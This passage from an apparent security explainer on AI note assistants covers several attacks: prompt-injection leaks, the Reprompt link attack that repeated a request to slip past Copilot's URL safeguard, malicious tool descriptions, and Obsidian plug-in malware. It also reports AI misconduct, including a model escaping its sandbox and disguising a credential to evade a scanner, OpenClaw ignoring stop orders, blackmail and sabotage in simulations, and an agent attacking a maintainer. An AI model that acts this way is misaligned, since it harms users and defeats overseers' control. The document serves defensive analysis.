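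The theft required both sending a message to oneself and displaying a picture in a chat, each of which looks harmless on its own. OpenAI's guide similarly notes that having a person approve every outgoing message doesn't prevent disclosure through another permitted route.

The attack worked in all five of PromptArmor's trials. If its true success rate is p, the chance of five successes in five independent trials is p⁵, which is below 5% when p is less than 0.55. The result is therefore good evidence that this particular attack succeeds more than half the time. PromptArmor confirmed that it also worked with Claude Opus 4.7, which searched more thoroughly and leaked more documents than automatic model selection did.

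PromptArmor attributes the risk to the product's design rather than a specific bug. It mainly advises administrators to reduce the number of files each user can reach. They can also block downloads, but then staff can open the affected files only in a browser and can't print them or use them in Word or Excel. Scheduled tasks increase the risk because Copilot Cowork runs them repeatedly without the user watching. In a post on the case, Willison calls preventing such leaks the biggest challenge in designing these systems.

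### How well users check actions

Users who are asked to approve an action could catch what the software misses, but only if they read the requests. Anthropic has tested whether they do.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm.

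Only 143 of the 1,053 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. Anthropic's classifier, which checks commands automatically in Claude Code's auto mode, would have blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers also became less careful as they worked, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic reports that the automatic check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused six that the check allowed. Based on its figures, the two kinds of review together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, only slightly more than the check alone. The remaining 110 would have passed both. Willison points out that the check alone still misses 11% of dangerous commands.

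The sampling error on the 13.6% is small, about two percentage points either way. The study's design is a bigger concern. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, and it does not name the vendor. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a mistake would not have hurt them. All the commands concerned programming, and the dangerous ones were meant to be obvious. An attacker would try to make a command look routine, which might fool both people and the classifier more often.

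Anthropic also doesn't report how many safe commands the classifier would have blocked in the study. Without that number, the 89% is an incomplete measure of quality, because a check that refused every command would have stopped all 1,053 dangerous ones but would be useless.

Data from ordinary use suggests the same thing but is harder to interpret. Users approve 97% of permission requests in Claude Code, and an earlier Anthropic account of its products put the figure at about 93%. Since most requests are probably harmless, even a careful user would approve most of them. Anthropic also found that, among sessions its safety software had flagged for review, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But a model graded the sessions, and the people who chose each mode may have been doing different work.

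These results allow a rough estimate for the targeted attack on the note owner, which had an estimated 17% chance of success. If the attack required an approval and the owner refused as often as the testers did, the chance would fall to about 15%. If an automatic check stopped 89% of the attempts, the chance would fall to about 2%. Removing the tool that the attack needs would reduce the chance to zero if no other tool could do the same job.

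Approval might work better for notes than for programming commands, because most people can judge a request to send a particular message to their landlord, but few can judge a line of code. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, which suggests that they look more closely at some requests, although they may reject plans for reasons unrelated to security. OpenAI recommends showing users the proposed effect and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service. The Frontier Model Forum warns that some approval steps may create only an "illusion of oversight", because users ignore them or click through.

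### Four settings for the 4,000 notes

OpenAI's guide suggests judging an agent by its "maximum completed effect", the most serious thing it can do before someone else has to make a decision. The table applies this to four settings, each adding to the permissions of the one above.

| Setting | Worst outcome | Lost usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | The owner acts on a false or incomplete answer | The owner must save summaries, organise notes, search the web and send messages without the assistant |
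| Answer and edit | The assistant damages or deletes notes, spreads a planted instruction, or copies private text into a shared folder | No web searches or messages |
| Edit and search the web | An attacker receives the contents of any note the assistant can read | No messages |
| Send messages | An attacker receives private notes, and other people receive false messages in the owner's name | None, unless the owner adds restrictions |

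If the assistant may only answer questions, the software should display plain text without outside images or active links, and should not save memories. This is enough for the lease question and for most others that the notes can answer. The owner can reduce the remaining risk by checking the notice period in the lease before acting on it.

An assistant that can edit notes saves much more work, because it can write summaries and organise clippings. The owner can limit the damage by controlling where and how it writes. Claude Cowork offers three levels of access to a folder: read only, read and write, and read and write without deleting. An assistant that can't delete a note might still replace its contents with a blank line, so the program should also keep earlier versions. A stricter option is to let the assistant write only in its own folder. It could then no longer damage the original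 4,000 notes, but the owner would have to move or correct them by hand. The folder should not be shared, and the program should not load outside images in the assistant's notes, since the Notion attack used such an image to steal a page.

Adding web search completes the lethal trifecta. Every search also brings in new outside text, so the owner can no longer estimate the risk from the 1,000 outside notes alone. Using stored pages, as Lockdown Mode does, would close much of the outbound channel, but the results would no longer be current. If the assistant searched before opening any private notes, the results would stay current, but it could not use a detail from the lease to refine its search. An owner who rarely needs the notes and the web in the same task loses little by searching with a separate assistant that has no access to the notes.

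Messages can do harm that the owner cannot undo. An instruction in the landlord's email could make the assistant send the owner's bank details to a stranger, or send the landlord a notice ending the lease. If the assistant may write only to the owner's own address, the program must also display those messages without loading outside images, as the Copilot Cowork attack shows. Alternatively, the assistant can write drafts that the owner sends from an ordinary mail program. The owner then sees the recipient and the full text, and makes perhaps a few decisions a week instead of 50 in a session. This adds a few seconds to each message, and nothing can be sent while the owner is asleep or away.

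## What can go wrong when every note really is the user's own?

Suppose the owner deletes the 1,000 outside notes and keeps only the 3,000 typed ones. Nobody else can edit the collection, and no note contains a planted instruction, so the assumption behind the notes-only idea now holds. An attacker can still reach the model through text that isn't stored as a note, or reach the notes without going through the assistant. An assistant can also do serious damage when nobody is attacking it.

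### Links that fill in the user's request

Many AI websites accept links that contain a prompt. When someone opens such a link, the site copies the prompt into the chat box, and some sites submit it immediately. This makes prompts easy to share, but it lets whoever wrote the link write what the model receives as the user's words.

Varonis' *Reprompt* describes how the security company used this feature to take data from Copilot Personal, Microsoft's assistant for consumers. The victim only had to click a link to Microsoft's own website. The attack then worked in three steps:

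1. The link submitted a request that made Copilot put a piece of personal information into a web address and open that address.
2. Copilot had a safeguard that removed private data from such addresses, but it checked only the first attempt. The request therefore told Copilot to do everything twice.
3. The attacker's server received the information and replied with a new request, and Copilot carried on from there.

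Successive requests obtained the user's location, other personal details and a summary of their last conversation. The exchange continued even if the user closed the chat. Because the later requests came from the server, someone who inspected the original link could not tell what information the attacker wanted.

The attacker could obtain only what Copilot could reach, and each piece had to fit into a web address, so Varonis overstates the danger when it claims that an attacker could take any type and amount of data. Microsoft fixed the flaw in January 2026, according to TechRepublic's *How ‘Reprompt’ Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026), and the flaw never affected business customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot. But in June, Varonis announced that it had found a similar attack on Copilot Enterprise Search, which has the same access to a company's files as the employee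 using it.

Limiting the assistant to clean notes would not have helped, because the attacker's words arrived as the user's request, as they did with the "Summarize with AI" buttons described earlier. Origin labels would fail too if the software marked everything in the chat box as the user's request.

Varonis advises users to click only links from trusted sources and to read any prefilled request before running it. The first precaution is hard to apply when a link leads to a real Microsoft page, and users can't read the request first if the site submits it immediately. Developers are better placed to fix this because they can make the software wait until the user presses a key.

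### Tool descriptions and skill files

A model needs a description of a tool to call it, so the software adds one to the context for each available tool, such as "Creates a calendar event. Requires a title and a date." The tool's developer writes this description, and the model may receive it in every conversation, even those where it never calls the tool.

If the owner connects a tool from another company, that company's description of the tool enters the context next to the assistant's own instructions. A dishonest developer could add an instruction to pass the text of any retrieved note to the tool. The owner may never see the description, and the developer can change it after the owner has approved the tool.

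Skill files are harder to deal with because the owner installs them for the assistant to obey. The software can treat a clipped recipe purely as information, but a skill treated that way would be useless. Attackers exploited this in the cases described earlier, where they altered a genuine skill or disguised a document as one.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains why a blanket rule against following instructions found in data is too blunt. An agent has to follow instructions on a web page when it learns to use a new online service from the service's documentation, or when it follows a link because the page suggests it. The paper also points out that agents have no equivalent of control-flow integrity, a protection in ordinary software that specifies which instructions a program may execute next. It adds that an agent can go wrong even if it ignores every outside instruction,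 because false data, such as the colleague's false email address described earlier, can end up in a tool call.

*You Told Me to Do It* (2026) studies a similar kind of text, README files, which explain how to install and use software. Its test set contains a harmless and an altered version of each file. The altered versions are used for attacks, and the harmless ones are used to measure how often a defence blocks genuine instructions. Someone installing a skill usually has only one version and must judge whether each step belongs there.

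A notes-only setting limits what the search may retrieve, but the software can load tool descriptions and skills without a search. The owner needs a separate policy for them, such as connecting few tools and reading a skill's raw text before installing it and again whenever it is updated.

### A shared vault that installed malware

The note-taking software can also be the weak point. In April 2026, Elastic Security Labs, the research team at the software company Elastic, described a campaign that used Obsidian to attack people working in finance and cryptocurrency. The attack did not use prompt injection and would have worked on a computer without an AI assistant.

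The attackers posed as a venture capital firm on LinkedIn, then moved the conversation to a Telegram group where several supposed partners discussed business with the target. They asked the target to view the firm's "management database" in Obsidian and supplied login details for a vault (a collection of notes) that they controlled. They then tried to persuade the target to turn on syncing for community plug-ins, which are extensions written by Obsidian users.

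Obsidian then downloaded two plug-ins along with the attackers' settings. One can run commands on the computer when a vault opens, and the attackers had set it to download malware. The other tidies the screen by hiding parts of Obsidian's interface. On Windows, the final program could record keystrokes and take screenshots. A separate series of programs attacked Macs, but the servers behind it were offline when Elastic investigated.

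Elastic repeated the method on two of its machines and found that Obsidian does not sync community plug-ins by default. Each device has its own setting for this, which the attackers could not switch on remotely. They had no flaw in Obsidian to exploit, so they needed the target's cooperation. In the one intrusion Elastic describes, its security product stopped the attack before the main malware ran. The report is good evidence of a real attempt, but it does not show how many people lost data.

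An owner with 3,000 clean notes in one vault could lose them by opening another person's vault on the same computer. Malware running under the owner's account can usually open the note files directly, so limits on what the assistant may read or send don't protect them. Leaving plug-in syncing off for a vault that someone else controls would have stopped this attack. An AI assistant for Obsidian may itself be a community plug-in, and then the owner must trust its developer as well as the model's provider.

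### When an assistant obeys a harmless note

People write many commands in their own notes. The owner may have typed "cancel the broadband" or "give the landlord notice" as a reminder, then changed their mind without deleting the note. They may also have saved old chatbot prompts. An assistant that retrieves such a note while answering another question could act on it.

A provenance label doesn't stop an assistant from mistaking a note for a current request. The label correctly shows that the owner wrote the note, but not whether the owner wants the assistant to act on it now. In the role-confusion experiments, models tended to treat text worded like a user's command as a user's command. Typed reminders are therefore likely to be more confusing than clipped articles, because they are in the user's own words.

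In *The Curse of Helpfulness*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how often harmless text of this kind distracts a model. In each test, the model gets a passage and one task, such as translating or polishing it. The passage contains three fragments that resemble instructions, such as an editor's comment about revising a paragraph or a leftover line about the output format. The model passes only if it does the task, keeps the right format and ignores all three fragments.

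In the Qwen3 family of open models, larger models did worse. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the pass rate fell from 65.97% for the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, to 37.6% for the largest, with 235 billion. The strict scoring may exaggerate this decline, because a model must meet all five criteria to pass. If it meets each criterion independently with probability c, it passes with probability c⁵, so a pass rate of 65.97% corresponds to a c of about 92%, and 37.6% to about 82%. The largest model may therefore have ignored most of the fragments even though it failed most of the tests.

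Su and colleagues suggest that larger models read too much into a text and mistake stray remarks for requests. To test this, they used perplexity (PPL), a measure of how improbable a text is according to a model. They compared distracted answers with correct ones:

R = PPL(distracted) / PPL(correct).

A high R means that the model assigns the distracted answers a much lower probability. R fell from 2.24 for the smallest model to 1.30 for one with 32 billion parameters. This fits the proposed explanation, but the largest Qwen3 model wrote all the distracted answers. The larger Qwen3 models might assign those answers a higher probability just because they write in a similar style.

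Reasoning before answering made standard-design Qwen3 models of up to about 32 billion parameters perform worse, but it helped three models that activate only part of the network for each token. Leading commercial models generally did better, but none resisted the fragments completely. The newest ones in the study, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, have since been replaced, so current models may do better. Training an 8-billion-parameter model with rewards for ignoring the fragments raised its pass rate from 54% to 66% when the task and passage arrived in one message, and from 60% to 75.5% when the task came from the system prompt.

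The models in these tests could only write text. A note assistant that made the same mistake might follow a saved prompt and answer the lease question in the wrong format, which would be a minor nuisance. If it could also send messages, it might message the landlord to give notice on the flat.

### A result that a model posted in public

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a case in which a model followed harmless instructions in a document over those of its user. The model was an internal one that could work on a task for very long periods. OpenAI tested it on a public challenge to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a significant improvement.

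OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat system, but the model followed the challenge's instructions to submit them to a public project on GitHub. Its test environment was meant to block outside access. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and posted the result.

The instruction was correct for the challenge's usual participants, and nobody had written it to mislead an AI system. It caused a leak because the model gave it priority over a direct order. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. Likewise, if an assistant published its owner's private note, deleting the post might not undo the harm.

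The model also tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a scanner detected a login credential and blocked its access, the model disguised the credential and tried again, openly stating in its messages that it was getting around the scanner. OpenAI concludes that checking actions one at a time is not enough, because each can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to something the user would have refused.

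OpenAI paused access to the model. It then trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can stop the session. When OpenAI reran some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated all the missed ones as low severity. One of these was a command to shut down every program the model was allowed to stop on a machine, which did no damage because it timed out, though some administrators would rate it as more severe. OpenAI has restored limited access and reports no serious circumvention in the weeks that followed.

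A model answering a question about a lease has much less time to look for weaknesses than one that works for hours. But the case is still a reason to test restrictions against a persistent model, because blocking an outbound channel protects the notes only if the block has no flaws.

### The inbox that OpenClaw deleted

An assistant can also lose the user's instruction altogether. In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI director at Meta, asked her OpenClaw assistant to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she gave permission. It began deleting emails anyway.

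Willison reproduces Yue's posts and her screenshot of the conversation. At 6:00 pm she asked the assistant what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it to stop three times, but it kept issuing commands to delete all emails older than a certain date except those on a list to keep. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, the deletions ended only when she shut down all the assistant's processes on that computer.

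According to Yue, her inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, the summarising step described earlier, and her instruction was lost in the process. The method had worked well on a small test inbox. Her account fits OpenAI's finding that models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks. But her orders to stop came after the deletions began, so compaction alone may not explain why the assistant didn't obey them. The software may have held her messages back until the assistant finished what it was doing.

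The assistant later admitted that it had violated her instruction, apologised and promised not to do it again. The promise offers little protection, because it is also just text in the context and a later summary could leave it out.

The owner of the 3,000 typed notes could have the same experience after asking which ones are duplicates. If each note has 300 tokens, opening all of them adds 900,000 tokens to the context, which may well trigger compaction. A successful trial on 20 notes would not reveal the problem. If the assistant has no permission to delete notes, they will all stay in place even when compaction drops its instructions.

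HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* reports a larger loss at a company called PocketOS. An agent running on Claude deleted the company's database along with its backups, and PocketOS lost an estimated three months of data. This account is second-hand, so it is weaker evidence than Yue's posts, but it illustrates why a backup is much less useful if the assistant can delete it too.

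### Blackmail in a fictional company

Yue's assistant seems to have lost track of what she wanted. In June 2025 Anthropic published experiments on a different failure, which it calls agentic misalignment, where a model understands what its operator wants but acts against it to pursue its own goal. The models worked as agents in a fictional company and read only the company's own mail, in which nobody had planted instructions.

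In the best-known scenario, the model faced shutdown and could blackmail someone at the company to prevent it. Models from several developers did so. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 had the highest blackmail rate of Anthropic's own models, at 96%. In another scenario, the model could pass confidential files to a competitor. The emails contained no planted instructions for a filter to find, and labeling them as written by the company's staff would have been correct.

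The 96% comes from an artificial scenario in which the researchers invented the company and its staff, and made the company's plans conflict with the model's goals. It is almost no guide to how often an assistant would misuse a real person's notes, since few people keep notes about shutting it down. But the experiment does show that private text can be unsafe for a model to read even when no attacker has touched it.

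Anthropic now thinks that the behaviour came mainly from the models' initial training on large amounts of text. Its later safety training used mostly ordinary chats, which did too little to discourage such behaviour in agents with tools. Adding examples of a model behaving well in similar scenarios reduced the misconduct rate only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the model's reasoning about its values, the rate fell to 3%. A much smaller set of examples, in which a user faced the dilemma and the model gave advice, worked just as well.

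Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5's own score is doubtful. Anthropic declined to report full results for a group of such tests in that model's system card (quoted in Willison, 2025), because the model had often said it was being tested and might behave differently in a real situation. Anthropic also found that Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on similar scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations more often than Opus 4.5 did.

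*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) independently repeated the blackmail and espionage scenarios with models from several vendors. In the espionage scenario, the models clearly refused to leak the files. In the blackmail scenario, they either refused or reached a length limit, apparently mid-refusal. The paper calls for harder and less public scenarios, which is sensible because newer models' training data may include descriptions of the original ones.

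In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for failures in new simulations. In the simulation most like a private note assistant, the model works on the laptop of Marcus, a fictional founder who is closing his company, and can read his files. Marcus asks it to tell the investors that they will share $180,000, but the files also show a $35,000 payment to his personal account.

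In one run, GPT-5.5 sent the notices, wrote a reply to a suspicious investor that left out the payment, and removed the payment from a spreadsheet when Marcus asked. It refused only to rewrite the minutes of a board meeting. In another run, it identified the fraud, sent facts from his files to the lawyer handling the closure, and later warned the investors, even though Marcus had told it to stop taking actions. Many people would prefer the second response, but it means that a model that can send messages may disclose its user's files on its own judgement, which could be mistaken.

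The researchers also simulated an AI laboratory in which the model had objected to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs (95% confidence interval about 34% to 74%). Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by such rates, because they were searching for failures and had adjusted this scenario while testing it on Gemini 3.1 Pro and another model. In 12 of the 20 runs, Gemini also wrote that the situation might be a test.

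They stress that none of their case studies happened in real life, but they also mention an incident that did. A volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used plotting program, rejected a contribution from an OpenClaw agent, and the agent then published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. We can't estimate from one incident how often this happens, but it shows that this sort of behaviour also occurs outside simulations.

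### What the model provider receives

Private notes also leave the user's control even when everything works as intended. Unless the model runs on the user's computer, the software sends the question and the retrieved passages to the company that provides the model. For the lease question, it sent three passages. Over time, the company may receive much of the collection.

Suppose the owner asks two questions a day and the software sends passages from five notes each time. That makes 3,650 selections in a year. If each selected one of the 3,000 notes at random, the share of the collection that the provider had received at least once would be about

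1 − (1 − 1/3000)^3650 ≈ 70%.

Real searches return some notes often, so the true share would probably be lower. The notes returned most often may also be the most important to the owner, such as those about money, health or housing. A program that uses a provider's service to build its search index may send that provider the whole collection on the first day.

Restrictions on outbound channels don't address this, because the owner has approved the provider as a recipient. The owner has to find out how long the company keeps the text, whether its staff may read it, whether the company trains models on it, and when it would hand the text to a court or government. The answers can differ between products from the same company, and between free and paid plans. A plug-in that sends requests through its developer's server adds another company to check.

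Running the model locally avoids the transfer, but the owner then needs a powerful enough computer and may have to accept a less capable model. The owner could compromise by using a local model for medical and financial notes and an online one for the rest, but would then have to keep the two groups apart.

### Private notes in answers to other people

An assistant can reveal one person's notes to another if several people use it. Suppose the owner lets their partner ask it questions, and the software always searches with the owner's access. When the partner asks about plans for June, the answer might include a surprise party or a passage from the owner's diary. To prevent this, the software has to check who is asking before it retrieves a note. Telling the model to keep the diary private is weaker, because the diary is still in its context and the model might reveal it.

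Staff also often have access to workplace files they don't know about. If someone accidentally shares a salary spreadsheet with the whole company, it may go unnoticed for years because nobody thinks to look for it. An assistant with the same access as an employee could find the spreadsheet when the employee asks about pay, and reveal its contents without breaking any access rules.

An assistant can disclose private information even when only its owner uses it, because people ask for help with text they intend to send. In *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026) tested what happens when a user pastes in text to edit and types a casual remark below it. The remark is meant for the assistant, but the model may include it in the edited text. In one test, the user pasted in a technical question and added "I barely slept last night". DeepSeek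 V4 Pro's edited version began one sentence of the question with "After a sleepless night".

The researchers tested 20 models on 300 texts. When the remark was on the line after the text, every model made this mistake, at rates from 7.7% to 66.7%. The table gives the percentage of texts in which each of three leading models included the remark.

| Layout | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
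|---|---|---|---|
| Remark on the next line | 19.0 | 32.0 | 29.3 |
| Blank line before the remark | 21.0 | 36.7 | 32.3 |
| Markers around the pasted text | 2.0 | 11.7 | 3.0 |
| Markers, plus an instruction to leave out anything outside them | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| No markers, and a remark that suits the text | 56.0 | 65.3 | 64.3 |

Markers helped 19 of the 20 models, but a blank line, which most people would use to separate a remark from the text, did not significantly help any of them. The models made the mistake most often when the remark suited the text, as when a programmer typed a code comment below some code.

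Panthi and colleagues wrote the test messages using only 24 different casual remarks, so the rates don't show how often the problem occurs in everyday use. They also tested text in the user's message, not stored notes, though the same layout is common in notes. The owner might keep a draft letter asking the landlord not to raise the rent, with a line below it saying that they could afford another £100 a month. That line is relevant to the letter, and if the assistant included it in the final version, the landlord would learn how much more to ask for.

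Claude Code's chat box in one popular code editor now marks long pastes so that the model can tell them from typed text. A note program couldn't separate the draft of this letter from the remark that way, because the owner typed both. The owner can keep such remarks in a separate note, or put markers around the draft and tell the assistant to ignore everything else. With either method, the owner still needs to read the finished letter before sending it.
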